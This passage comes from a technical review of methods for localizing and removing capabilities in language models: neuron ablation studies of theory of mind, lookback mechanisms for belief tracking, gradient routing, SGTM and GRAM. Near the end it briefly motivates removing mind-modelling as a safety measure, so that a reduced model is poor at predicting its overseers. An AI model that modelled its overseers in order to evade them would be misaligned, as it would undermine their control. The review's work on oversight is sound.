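Formal reasoning tasks make up 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs, so the overall figure of 25.9 mostly describes arithmetic, logic and code. For social reasoning, the gap between same-domain and cross-domain damage was not statistically significant (p = 0.074). Disabling neurons from other domains lowered social scores by 3.7 points, nearly half as much as disabling social neurons did. The overlap among the social tasks' neurons was significant, at 8.6 per cent against 3.0 per cent.

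These tasks are also doubtful measures of mind-modelling. Only two of the nine concern beliefs or goals, and neither resembles the test with Sally's marble. In six of the others, the answer depends on whether something is good or bad. The model chooses between joyful and sad, proud and ashamed, moral and immoral, or helping and coercing. Neurons that distinguish good from bad could account for much of the overlap without representing anyone's mind. Han and colleagues checked that the overlap isn't due only to similar wording. They also report that GPT-2, which is too weak to solve the reasoning tasks, doesn't separate the three kinds of reasoning. Both checks count against a trivial explanation, but neither seems to rule out the possibility that the neurons are responding to good and bad.

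Their main intervention is also harsher than deletion, because it gives the model evidence for the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B they also tried setting the neurons to zero, which is much closer to what a developer would do. Scores on other social tasks then fell by only 1.5 points, compared with 5.6 under the main intervention. Zeroing still lowered scores more on social tasks than on others, so the neurons have some specific role in social reasoning, but the model could clearly do most of it without them.

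Disabling more neurons does more damage both within a domain and outside it. Disabling the top 5 per cent in the same model with the harsher method lowered accuracy by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 points outside it, averaged over the four domains. The specialized neurons are only the most specialized part of a much larger set, most of which is also used for other tasks.

### A weak point in the network

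Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, found far smaller targets by looking at single weights. They computed the gradient of the loss for each weight on a set of theory-of-mind stories, squared it, and averaged over the stories. In a trained network, this average roughly indicates how much the loss would rise if the weight changed. They picked the most sensitive weights, excluded any that were also highly sensitive on ordinary web text, and replaced the rest with the average of the other weights in the same matrix.

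Changing about one weight in 100,000 lowered the average score over eight kinds of theory-of-mind question from 61.7 to 49.0 in Llama-3-8B and from 66.9 to 43.4 in Qwen2.5-7B. Changing random weights had no such effect. The researchers tried a range of proportions of weights for each model and reported the one that hurt theory of mind most, so these figures probably exaggerate the damage somewhat.

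The averages also combine gains on some questions with losses on others. In some of the stories, a container is mislabelled. After the change, the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B improved from 87.5 to 96.0 per cent on questions about a character who has seen only the label, but fell from 41 to 17 per cent when the character had opened the container. So this model could still attribute a false belief, but it had become worse at recognizing when a character knows the truth.

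The damage extended well beyond theory of mind. The models became worse at repeating a passage of up to 100 tokens, which Wu and colleagues call contextual localization, and most of them also did worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. These wider effects seem to come from how the models handle word order. An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token, and gives more weight to tokens whose keys have a larger dot product with the query. Rotary position encoding rotates parts of both vectors by angles that depend on each token's position, so the dot product depends on the distance between tokens. The sensitive weights were most prominent in the matrices that produce the queries and keys, and they affected the components of those vectors with the largest values.

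Changing these weights also disrupted the way many attention heads direct spare attention to the first token of a text, where it does little harm. The average angle between the queries and the first token's key grew from about 66 to 69 degrees, and the vectors became slightly shorter. Calculated from those averages, the dot product fell by roughly a fifth. Some of the spare attention then went to tokens that should not have received it, such as commas. In Jamba, a model without rotary encoding, the researchers found no weights whose change significantly hurt theory of mind, although Jamba also differs from the other models in other ways.

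Theory of mind depends on these weights, but the network doesn't store it in them. A store of the capability would have to hold what the network has learned about beliefs, and deleting it should not affect unrelated skills such as copying text. After these weights are deleted, the other 99,999 in every 100,000 still hold whatever the network learned, so a little more training would probably repair the damage.

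The selection procedure may favour such weak points. Wu and colleagues measured sensitivity to theory of mind only on the last token of each story, where the model has to retrieve a detail from earlier on. They measured sensitivity to ordinary language on every token, most of which don't require this kind of retrieval. A weight vital for retrieving details would therefore tend to stay on the theory-of-mind list, even if it had nothing to do with minds.

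### How one model keeps track of beliefs

Retrieval is also central to the most detailed account of how a language model answers questions about beliefs. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues examined Llama-3-70B-Instruct on very simple stories. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model must say what Carla believes the cup contains.

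As the model reads, it marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind, using what the researchers call ordering IDs. Carla is the second character, the cup the second object and coffee the second drink. At the token "coffee", the model stores the marks for Carla and the cup next to the mark for the drink. When it reads the question, it puts a second copy of the marks for Carla and the cup at the final token. Because the two copies match, an attention head at the final token can find the earlier one and retrieve the mark for "second drink". A similar step then uses that mark to retrieve the word "coffee".

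Prakash and colleagues call each such step a lookback. It works like a cloakroom ticket, with one half on the coat and the other in its owner's pocket. The example begins with a binding lookback, followed by an answer lookback. The model uses a third kind, the visibility lookback, when the story specifies whether one character can see what the other does. It creates a mark for that relation and uses the mark to retrieve what the observed character did, so that it can take this into account when working out the observer's beliefs.

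To test for the binding lookback, the researchers wrote a second version of the story with its two sentences swapped, and copied the vectors at "beer" and "coffee" from that version into the original. This changed the information about order but not the words, and the model then tended to answer "beer" instead of "coffee". The effect was strongest in layers 33 to 38 of 80, and the researchers traced it to a subspace of just 14 dimensions. This is much better evidence of a mechanism than a drop in test scores, because the researchers predicted the specific wrong answer.

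Most of this mechanism does not look specific to beliefs. Carla filled the cup herself, so her belief matches the facts, and a model could answer by looking up what the cup contains. The same two lookbacks would presumably answer a question about which drawer holds the spoons. Prakash and colleagues regard the lookback as a general basis for conditional reasoning. This fits the findings that ablating theory-of-mind units also harms entity tracking and that sensitive weights matter for copying text.

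The visibility lookback is the best candidate for a part that serves only beliefs. It handles the fact that people learn from what they see, which is an important part of the Sally test. But it might handle a story in which one computer receives another's files and a third does not just as well. A researcher could test this by disabling the visibility lookback and asking the model about both kinds of story. If the model got worse only at the questions about people, the network would have something like the clean boundary that Chandra and colleagues built into their programming language.

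### Finding a capability and placing it

Differences in method explain a good part of the disagreement between these studies. The two studies with the weakest results used only twenty stories and chose units by activity alone. Tsvilodub and colleagues used far more items and found a small but real effect. Han and colleagues used larger models, chose neurons by their influence on the answer, and found a clearer effect, though for a broader kind of social reasoning that is less about mental states. A useful next study would combine these last two approaches by applying attribution patching, which Tsvilodub and colleagues mention as one way to get a more precise picture, to stories that differ only in whether the question concerns a belief.

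For now, the most plausible reading is that large models have some neurons that matter more for social reasoning than for other things, but removing them leaves most of the model's social reasoning intact. None of these results would justify deleting part of an ordinary model in the hope of removing its theory of mind.

That is less discouraging for gradient routing than it sounds. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight, so the rest of the network can also learn what the specialized neurons learn. A localizer can only find where a capability happened to become strongest, whereas with gradient routing the developer chooses the place in advance. Shilov and colleagues chose theirs without first checking whether such a network would normally keep biology in one place. Localizers could still be useful afterwards, to look for traces of theory of mind outside the designated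 parameters or to check that a purpose-built social expert works as intended.

The shared machinery is a more serious problem for routing. A network needs entity tracking to follow a recipe or a computer program, so it will learn that skill from retain data even if every story about beliefs trains only the designated parameters. After deletion, it could still track who did what to which object and retrieve the details. If Prakash and colleagues are right about the mechanism, it would lack only the part that works out who saw what, which may take little training to relearn.

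## Training with gradient masks in an ordinary network

A developer can try to place a capability in chosen weights by controlling which weights each training example can change. Cloud and colleagues proposed this method, called gradient routing, in October 2024, and Shilov and colleagues published a more effective version in December 2025. The networks are ordinary, apart from a few neurons added in some experiments. Neither group tried the method on mind-modelling, so their results apply to it only by analogy.

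### How gradient routing changes backpropagation

A network's calculation forms a graph. Each node computes a value from earlier nodes, and the last node is the loss, L. To find how much the loss depends on a node v, backpropagation takes every node u that v feeds into, multiplies the effect of v on u by the effect of u on the loss, and adds up the results. Gradient routing puts an extra weight on each term of that sum:

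Rᵢ(v) = Σ αᵢ(v,u) × Rᵢ(u) × ∂u/∂v

Here i is the training example, and the sum covers every node u that v feeds into. The derivative ∂u/∂v measures how fast u changes when v changes. R is the routed derivative, which training uses in place of the true gradient. It equals 1 at the loss. The developer chooses α, which can differ for each connection and example.

If every α is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. An α of 0 stops the learning signal at that connection, a value between 0 and 1 weakens it, and a negative value reverses it. Suppose a node feeds two others, and its gradient is the sum of 0.4 from the first connection and 0.6 from the second. The gradient is normally 1.0, but it falls to 0.4 if α is 0 on the second connection.

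A developer doesn't need to rewrite backpropagation to do this. One line of code, applied to a layer's output, is enough:

x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()

The function detach returns the same value but lets no gradient flow back through it. If act is 5 and the mask is 0.3, the line computes 1.5 + 3.5 = 5, the layer's normal output, but only 0.3 of the gradient passes back. The forward pass is therefore unchanged, and the whole network still contributes to every prediction. The mask restricts only how each example updates the parameters. Masking adds very little computation because the developer masks only a small share of the graph's connections. Using one mask for each class of data, instead of one for each example, saves memory.

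### Digits and place names

Cloud and colleagues began with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs the image from it. They used images of handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection and a code of 32 numbers. Images of 0 to 4 trained the encoder only through one half of the code, and images of 5 to 9 only through the other half. The researchers then trained a separate decoder to reconstruct all ten digits from the half reserved for 5 to 9. If that half contained no information about 0 to 4, the decoder should fail to reconstruct those digits.

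| How the encoder was trained | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing, with penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Penalties, no routing | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| On 5–9 only, no penalties | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| On 5–9 only, with a penalty on the size of the code | 0.27 | 0.11 |

The errors are average differences per pixel. The penalties discouraged large numbers in the code and correlations between its two halves. With the penalties, routing kept the low digits out of the reserved half, but without them it failed to separate the two groups.

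The most worrying result for mind-modelling comes from the encoder trained only on the digits 5 to 9, without penalties. Its code was just as good for digits it had never been trained on, such as 0 and 3, presumably because all digits are made of similar strokes. A network trained without false-belief stories might likewise be able to represent beliefs, using what it has learned about tracking objects and events. Cloud and colleagues call the separation of digits "unnatural" and think this is why it needed such heavy penalties. They repeated the experiment on photographs of 100 kinds of object and again got a clear split, but the network became noticeably worse at classifying them.

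They next trained a language model with 303 million parameters. Whenever the next token was "California", they masked the gradient at the outputs of layers 6 to 18 so that it could pass through only one position in the residual stream. They trained normally on every other token. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that position included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, with Yosemite, Schwarzenegger and almonds further down the list.

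The researchers then subtracted 30 from that position while the model was writing. Four of the five resulting passages mentioned California, and the other was about the nervous system. Without this change, none of five passages did. Routing one word had therefore drawn related words to the same place, which is an early sign of absorption.

The related words were mostly other places and things associated with the state. Routing "believes" would presumably attract "thinks" and "doubts" in the same way, but it is much less clear that it would attract a sentence such as "Tom looked in the bowl", which contains no such word.

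### Expand, route, ablate

To remove a capability from a language model, Cloud and colleagues used a procedure they call Expand, Route, Ablate. They add neurons to some layers, route the forget data to those neurons during training, and then delete them. A little more training on retain data repairs some of the damage from the deletion.

The researchers first tried this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on 400,000 simple children's stories. The forget data were all the stories containing "tree", "forest", "woodland" or their plurals. The researchers added 64 MLP neurons to each of the first five of the model's eight layers. They routed a token more strongly the more common it was in forget stories relative to the others. "Tree" appeared only in forget stories, so the original neurons in those layers got an α of −0.75, which trained them against predicting the word while the new neurons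 learned to predict it. "Bird" was about four times as common in forget stories as in the others, so the original neurons learned from it at about 27 per cent of normal strength. "Room" was more common in the other stories, so the whole network learned from it as usual.

When the researchers labelled every forget story, data filtering best withstood retraining on 64 of those stories, and retraining undid most of the effect of RMU. When they labelled only some, Expand, Route, Ablate removed more than any other method they tried, including filtering. Adding and deleting neurons in a model trained without routing had almost no effect, so the routing had put something in the new neurons that the other model didn't keep there.

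Routing data made the model worse, and routing more of it made the model worse still. Asked to continue a story about a kind girl named Lily, with no trees in it, the model wrote that she saw "a sad boy sitting bald man sitting heart empty". A model trained on filtered stories stayed fluent, but when its prompt introduced a big oak tree, it wrote that "his name was Bob" and that he went to a shop for thread. It had learned nothing about trees, so it used what it had learned about characters. A model without mind-modelling might similarly use physical facts, and predict that people will look for things where those things really are.

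The larger experiment used a model with 0.7 billion parameters and 20 layers, trained on about 13 billion tokens of educational web pages and some text on hazardous biology. The researchers picked 20 tokens, among them "COVID", "DNA" and "vaccine", and routed them to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. They then deleted those neurons and trained the model briefly on web pages. Finally, they tried to restore its knowledge of virology by training it for 20 steps on two documents about hazardous biology.

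| Text | Loss before deletion | After deletion | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
| The same text, leaving out the 20 routed tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 |
| Educational web pages | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

Right after deletion, the model's performance had dropped at least as much on web pages as on biology, so the evidence for selective removal comes from the retraining. After retraining, loss on biology was still 0.182 above its starting point, so the model typically gave the right token a probability about 17 per cent lower than before deletion. The loss was nearly as high when the researchers ignored the 20 routed tokens, so the model hadn't just stopped predicting those words.

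However, the two kinds of text were not treated equally. The repair used about 4 million tokens of web pages, while the attempt to restore virology used the same two documents repeatedly. When the researchers later retrained the model on its original mixture of text, the loss on web pages returned almost to its old level, while the loss on biology stayed about 0.1 above its old level. This fairer comparison suggests that the selective effect was real but small.

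The method also takes a lot of tuning. Cloud and colleagues found the results sensitive to which tokens they routed, where they routed them and how strong the masks were, and they had no settled way to choose these settings. They also tried and failed to apply Expand, Route, Ablate to models that had already finished their main training. A developer who wanted to confine mind-modelling would therefore probably have to train a new model from scratch for each configuration.

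### Masking activations or parameters

Shilov and colleagues' version, Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM), masks the gradients of the weights. Cloud and colleagues had instead masked the gradients of activations, the values that neurons compute. We can see why this difference matters in a very small MLP layer.

Suppose the residual stream is a single number x, and the layer has one designated neuron and one ordinary neuron. Each neuron multiplies x by its incoming weight to get its value, multiplies that value by its outgoing weight, and adds the result to the stream. Let x be 1. The designated neuron has an incoming weight of 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 1, and the ordinary neuron has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 0.5. Then

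new x = 1 + (0.5 × 1) + (2 × 0.5) = 2.5

Suppose the example is forget data and the gradient of the loss with respect to the new x is 1. The gradient for an outgoing weight is then the neuron's value. The gradient for an incoming weight is the outgoing weight multiplied by x. The gradient passed back to earlier layers is 1 from the direct path, plus the product of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights.

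| Gradient on a forget example | No masking | Activations masked | Parameters masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designated neuron, incoming weight | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Designated neuron, outgoing weight | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary neuron, incoming weight | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary neuron, outgoing weight | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Signal to earlier layers | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Masking the ordinary neuron's activation blocks the gradient at the neuron's value, so the incoming weight doesn't change. But the outgoing weight's gradient doesn't pass through that value. The weight still receives its full gradient of 2, so the forget data keeps changing a weight that the developer will keep. The block also cuts the gradient passed to earlier layers from 2.5 to 1.5, so designated weights in those layers learn from a distorted gradient.

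With parameter masking, the developer computes every gradient as usual and then sets those of the ordinary weights to zero before the update, so the forget example changes only the designated neuron. Earlier layers still receive the correct signal. Both methods fit the general formula, but parameter masking applies α to the connections that lead out of a weight instead of those that lead out of a neuron.

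When Shilov and colleagues tested both methods on removing biology, the activation version learned very slowly. Its final losses, on biology and on everything else, were about the same as those of a model trained on lightly filtered data a fifth of the way through its training. This comparison overstates the effect of where the mask is applied, because the activation version also left some layers unmasked.

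A more closely matched comparison supports the same choice. The researchers changed SGTM only by letting forget data update the outgoing weights of every MLP and attention head. The model kept more general knowledge than with full SGTM, but it also kept so much biology that simple filtering gave a better trade-off. This suggests that the outgoing weights are a route by which information from forget data reaches the rest of the network.

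### Three classes of data

SGTM gives a different treatment to each of its three classes of data:

| Data | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget | Normal | Gradients of the ordinary weights set to zero | Designated only |
| Unlabelled | Normal | Normal | All |
| Retain | Designated weights set to zero | Normal | Ordinary only |

Retain data can't change the designated weights because they are temporarily set to zero in the forward pass. The designated neuron's value is then zero, so the gradient for its outgoing weight is zero. The gradient for its incoming weight is also zero, because the outgoing weight is zero.

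This step changes the forward pass, so SGTM is more than gradient routing as Cloud and colleagues defined it. The step trains the network to predict ordinary text without the designated weights. When the developer permanently sets those weights to zero at the end of training, the network therefore does not need the kind of repair training that followed deletion in the earlier experiments.

Shilov and colleagues make one small adjustment before measuring the loss, because deletion can leave a model giving some words extremely low probabilities, which would make the removal look more thorough than it is. Using both forget and retain data, they train one correction for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, which raises or lowers that token's score in every context. They do the same for the filtered models.

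### Removing Spanish

In the first test of SGTM, the researchers trained a model with 64 million parameters on the same kind of children's stories, in English and in a Spanish translation by the language model Claude 3 Haiku. The Spanish text was the forget data and made up 718 million of the roughly 1.2 billion tokens, partly because the tokenizer was built for English and splits Spanish words into more pieces. In each layer, the researchers designated one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons for the Spanish data.

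They moved some of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled data. Filtering quickly became less effective, because even a small number of missed stories taught the model some Spanish. SGTM was affected much less. With 1 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, its final loss on Spanish was almost as high as that of a model that had seen no Spanish. It also did better than the activation-masking method on both languages, whatever share of the Spanish stories was unlabelled.

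Filtering still produced a better model of English. SGTM's final loss on English was about what the filtered model reached after 80 per cent of its training, although SGTM had trained on the same English stories plus all the Spanish ones. To account for this difference in quality, Shilov and colleagues compare the models' losses on Spanish at equal loss on English, and by that standard SGTM does better.

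They also simulated classifiers ranging from perfect to useless. When the classifier found all the Spanish, filtering removed it as well as SGTM did. SGTM's advantage was largest when the classifier found 40 to 80 per cent of it, and its disadvantage on English shrank as the classifier got worse. This is encouraging for mind-modelling, where a classifier would probably miss a lot.

But the researchers chose the missed stories at random, so these resembled the labelled ones. A classifier for mental content would miss particular kinds of text, such as flattery that never mentions a feeling, or stories about true beliefs. A network that had learned to handle explicit false beliefs in its designated weights might not use those weights for such passages.

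### Removing biology

The other test, on the 254-million-parameter Wikipedia model, is closer to real conditions. Shilov and colleagues labelled the articles with Wikipedia's own topic classifier. They gave each article only its most likely topic, so plenty of biology remained in articles with other labels. The articles labelled as biology contained 3.7 per cent of the tokens and served as forget data. They picked a tenth of the other articles at random as retain data and left the rest unlabelled.

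They compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only the articles labelled as biology. The strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered models trained on other articles in place of the removed ones.

Differences in loss are hard to interpret, since a drop from 10 to 9 takes much less training than a drop from 3 to 2. Shilov and colleagues therefore trained ordinary models of four sizes and fitted a curve to their results:

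loss = a × C^(−b)

C is the training compute, and a and b are constants they fitted separately for each group of subjects. The curve converts any final loss into the compute that an ordinary model would need to reach it. They report the shortfall as a penalty, so a model with a 5 per cent penalty performs like an ordinary one trained with 95 per cent of the compute. A negative penalty means the model did better than the ordinary one.

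| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge and harmed knowledge of neighbouring subjects much less than the strict filter did. The higher loss on biology was spread over many tokens, not concentrated in a few extreme ones. A second experiment, which removed military topics instead, showed the same pattern.

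A penalty of 38 per cent on medicine, chemistry and the environment is still large, and it should be the main concern for anyone considering this method for mind-modelling. Mind-modelling has more closely related subjects than biology does, including history, law, fiction, politics and everyday conversation, so a similar penalty would affect much of what people use language models for.

Shilov and colleagues present all this as a proof of concept. Their models are tiny by current standards, and they measured loss instead of testing what the models could do.

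### The cost in compute

The SGTM paper gives the penalty on general knowledge as 6 per cent in its introduction and 5 per cent in its results, and the appendix that derives the penalty contains both figures. Shilov and colleagues do not explain the difference. It may be due to rounding, since a model with a penalty of 5.4 per cent would need 5.7 per cent more compute to catch up.

Both figures compare SGTM with a model that keeps its biology knowledge. A developer choosing between SGTM and filtering should compare SGTM's 5 per cent penalty with the weak filter's 10 per cent gain, a gap of about 15 percentage points. SGTM uses compute to train on forget data and then deletes what the designated weights learned from it, while filtering uses that compute to train on other text.

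This matters more as the forget data grows. In the Wikipedia experiment, the ordinary weights learned nothing from the 3.7 per cent of tokens in biology articles, which by itself could explain most of a 5 per cent penalty. Shilov and colleagues point out that biology is probably more common in their data than dangerous material would be in practice, so the penalty for removing such material might be smaller. Text that involves modelling minds, however, is more common than biology. If a developer labelled half of all text as forget data, the ordinary weights would learn from only the other half, and the penalty could be closer to 50 per cent than to 5. Leaving most of the mental content unlabelled would avoid much of this penalty, but the outcome would then depend on absorption.

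### Choosing the masks for mental states

Cloud and colleagues masked only some of the layers in their larger models, while SGTM masks all of them. Masking every layer seems clearly better for text about mental states, because the developer doesn't have to guess where the model will represent them. Prakash and colleagues traced one step of belief tracking to a narrow band of layers, but a different model may do this step elsewhere, and any layer without a mask can learn from the forget data.

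Deciding which parts of a layer to designate is harder. Cloud and colleagues used only MLP neurons, partly because earlier research suggested that models store facts there and partly because routing to attention heads did more damage to the rest of the model. That made sense for virology, which consists largely of facts. But following what a character believes depends heavily on retrieving details from earlier in the text, which is done by attention heads. One designated head per layer was enough for SGTM to remove biology, but mental states might need several.

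The designated part also has to be big enough. In the Wikipedia model it had about 4.2 million weights, or 1.7 per cent of the total, which was too few to learn biology well. The model had an 85 per cent penalty on biology even before deletion, which means that much of the apparent removal was a failure to learn.

If the designated part is too small to model minds well, the weights that remain after deletion could learn some of that capability. Unlabelled data trains the whole network, so when the designated weights predict it badly, the ordinary weights have more error left to correct. This could matter even to a developer who only wants the reduced model.

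Shilov and colleagues also tried a looser arrangement, with 256 designated neurons per layer, that let biology articles update the outgoing MLP weights and the embedding table, which turns each token into its starting vector. The penalty on biology was then 30 per cent before deletion and 88 per cent after. A developer could offer the complete model to trusted users and the reduced one to everyone else. For mind-modelling, though, 88 per cent may be too little, since the safety argument depends on the reduced model being poor at predicting its overseers.

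Whether to mask the embeddings depends on the vocabulary. In the Spanish experiment, the researchers let text in both languages update the embeddings, because many Spanish tokens never occur in English and would otherwise have had no useful vectors. Text about mental states has hardly any vocabulary of its own. A network will learn good vectors for "bowl" and "drawer" from recipes and furniture catalogues, so masking the embeddings would do little harm. Leaving them unmasked would let belief stories shape the vectors for words like "thinks" and "wants", which are in a part of the network that the developer will not delete.

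The strength of the masks is another choice. SGTM only sets gradients to zero, whereas the α of −0.75 in the story experiment trained the original neurons to make the forget words less likely. Doing this for mental states would be risky, because it penalises the ordinary weights for showing a capability, and routing was chosen partly to avoid such penalties. Ward and colleagues changed the strength more safely. They trained two sets of added weights, only one of them removable. When an example could train only the removable set, they doubled that set's update to keep the total amount of learning about the same.

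SGTM also labels whole examples, which is a poor fit for stories in which only one word depends on a belief. A developer could split the loss on such a story into two parts, one for the tokens that depend on somebody's mind and one for the rest, and run a separate backward pass for each so that the masks can differ within the story. Since a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, training on those stories would take roughly two-thirds more compute.

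The retain label needs more care than the forget label. A forget story left unlabelled can still train the designated weights. If a developer wrongly labels it as retain data, SGTM switches those weights off, and the ordinary weights must learn to predict the story alone. This hardly mattered for biology, where a random tenth of the other articles worked well enough as retain data. A random tenth of ordinary writing would be full of people acting on their beliefs, so SGTM would train the ordinary weights to model minds, which it is meant to prevent. The retain data would have to come from text with as few people in it as possible, such as tables, proofs and parts lists. A network that had practised working without the designated weights only on such text would be badly prepared to handle anything else once those weights were deleted.

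## Training with added modules and removable experts

A developer can also train a separate component for a capability and leave that component out of the finished network. The developer then doesn't have to choose heads and neurons inside an ordinary layer, but the remaining parts of the network may learn the capability too. Researchers have built such components for subjects and sources of text, so this evidence too applies to mind-modelling only by analogy.

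### One expert for each source of text

In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) replaced every MLP in a transformer with eight parallel ones, called experts. Each expert served one source of text, such as court opinions, medical papers, Reddit comments or product reviews. During training, a document's label determined which expert processed it, so the expert for court opinions never processed a product review. All eight sources shared attention heads and embeddings.

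After training, the model can also handle text of unknown origin by estimating which sources it resembles. Bayes' rule gives the weight of each expert:

weight of expert j = p(text so far | j) × p(j) ÷ (sum of this product over all experts)

Suppose the medical and news experts start out equally likely, and the text so far has a probability of 0.0003 under the medical expert and 0.0001 under the news expert. The model then combines their outputs with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If a developer disables the medical expert, the remaining experts take over its weight.

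Gururangan and colleagues disabled each expert in turn and measured the model's perplexity on that expert's source. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The average was 18.2 with the right expert and 28.5 without it. Models trained from scratch without the source averaged 30.6, so disabling an expert came fairly close to never having trained on its text. On web pages, the model with its expert disabled did slightly worse than the one trained without them. The researchers took these results as a sign that most of what a model learns about a source goes into that source's expert. But they warned that the shared attention heads and embeddings learn from every source, so disabling an expert doesn't guarantee that the model has forgotten anything.

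Dividing text by source wouldn't isolate mind-modelling, because court opinions, reviews and Reddit comments all depend on what people believe and want. Each expert would presumably learn its own version of the skill, so disabling one would leave the other seven versions intact.

Some later designs give firmer guarantees about data. In *FlexOlmo* (2025), each owner of private data trains an expert separately, alongside a shared public model, and anyone running the combined model can leave that expert out. Fanì and Ersoy (2026), in *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models*, average the attention weights of several specialist models and keep their MLPs as separate experts. They can remove a model's contribution to the average exactly. If a weight is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in four models, the average is 0.5, and removing the last model gives (4 × 0.5 − 0.8) ÷ 3 = 0.4, the average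 of the other three. These guarantees cover only what the specialists added. A public or common starting model trained on ordinary text would already be able to model minds, and would keep that ability after every specialist was removed.

### A core that is always on

Roland and colleagues' method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), keeps one large MLP in each layer, called the core, and adds a much smaller MLP for each subject that the developer may want to remove. With four subjects, the layer computes

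output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + m₃ × module₃(x) + m₄ × module₄(x)

Each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. During training, the label on the data determines which modules are on, and the developer decides which ones to keep afterwards. GRAM has no router, unlike most mixture-of-experts models. Because the core runs on every example, a module for virology doesn't have to learn English grammar, only what the core can't supply.

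A batch of virology text runs through the core and the virology module. It always updates the module, and it updates the rest of the network with a probability that Roland and colleagues call the auxiliary spread. A batch of ordinary text runs through the core and updates it. With a probability called the core robustness, the batch also runs through one randomly chosen module and updates that too. The last setting, the auxiliary factor, controls how often the model trains on a specialist subject. A factor of 3 means three times as often as the subject's share of the data would imply. The extra batches replace ordinary text, so the total compute stays the same.

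To compare these choices, Roland and colleagues convert each loss into a compute ratio, which is roughly one minus the compute penalty that Shilov and colleagues report. They fit a curve to the loss of an ordinary model throughout its training. Suppose this model trains for 10,000 steps, and its curve reaches a loss of 3.2 on virology at step 6,500. Another model that finishes training with the same loss has a compute ratio of 0.65, which means it predicts virology text about as well as the ordinary model did 65 per cent of the way through. The ratio of a model trained on filtered data is a more realistic target than a ratio near zero, because any competent model can predict much of a virology paper from what it has learned about English and science in general.

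The researchers varied the settings on a model with 26 million parameters, trained on children's stories. Raising the auxiliary spread from 0 to 1 improved the ratio on ordinary stories from 0.90 to 0.97, because the core could learn from more text, but it also raised the ratio on the removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89. They recommend a spread of 0.3 to 0.5, deliberately accepting some leakage to get a better core. That is reasonable for virology, but in mind-modelling, a spread of 0.5 would let half the batches labelled as depending on somebody's beliefs also train the core, which the developer keeps.

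Core robustness matters mostly to a developer who wants to switch modules on and off. When it was set to 0, the model scored 0.98 on ordinary stories with every module deleted, but only 0.87 with one module on, because the modules had never processed such stories. At intermediate values, it scored about 0.93 with or without a module. At 1, a module was always on during training on ordinary stories, and the score without any modules fell to 0.79. A developer who only wanted a network without mind-modelling could set core robustness to 0, though removal would be slightly weaker.

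### From children's stories to 5 billion parameters

The stories came from a synthetic collection of about 2 million, sorted into 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave a module to each of the first four topics in alphabetical order: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. They compared GRAM with DEMix, models trained on filtered data, and adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. They trained each adapter on one topic after training the main model without any of the four.

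| Method | Ordinary stories | Topics kept | Topics removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Filtering, one model per version | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Adapters on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

GRAM nearly matched filtering with one training run, where filtering needed five. DEMix had the lowest score on removed topics only because it did poorly on everything. Without a shared core, each of its experts had to learn the basics of the language from the few stories on its own topic. Mind-modelling wouldn't have this particular problem, since so much text involves it.

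A sample story about a deadline is a slightly closer parallel to mind-modelling than virology is, because a plot can involve time pressure without much specialist vocabulary. In the prompt, a boy is waiting to light fireworks and has only ten minutes left. With the deadline module on, the model's story mentioned a clock ticking down. With the module deleted, the model wrote a fairly coherent story in which nobody hurried. Roland and colleagues chose this example as an illustration, so it proves little. The boy in that second story still had hopes and worries, as characters do in stories on every topic. Labelling stories by topic did nothing to keep the modelling of those feelings out of the core.

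Further runs increased the number of modules from 4 to 20 while the share of ordinary stories stayed at four-fifths. The ratio stayed at about 0.9 on the topics that were kept and between 0.65 and 0.74 on those that were removed. A developer could therefore consider a module for each of the seven categories in ATOMS, and might remove beliefs and intentions while keeping the simpler emotions. But each story in the experiment had one topic label, and the ATOMS categories overlap too much to label stories that way.

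The main experiment trained a model with 800 million parameters on about 16 billion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and computer code. The subjects to be removed were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each had about 40 million tokens, and together they equalled 1 per cent of the ordinary text. Each module had 49 million parameters. GRAM's results were again close to those of filtering for the ordinary text, the subjects kept and the subjects removed. In a few example sentences, deleting a module raised the loss mainly on specialist words such as "latency" and "viral" and hardly affected words like "the".

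The developer can keep any combination of the four modules, which gives 16 versions of the model from one training run. The developer can also turn a module down instead of off. As Roland and colleagues raised a module's weight from 0 to 1, the model's score on that subject rose steadily to about that of the ordinary model, and its score on other text stayed the same. An overseer could vary the weight to study how an assistant's behaviour changes with its ability to model minds, before deciding whether to delete the module.

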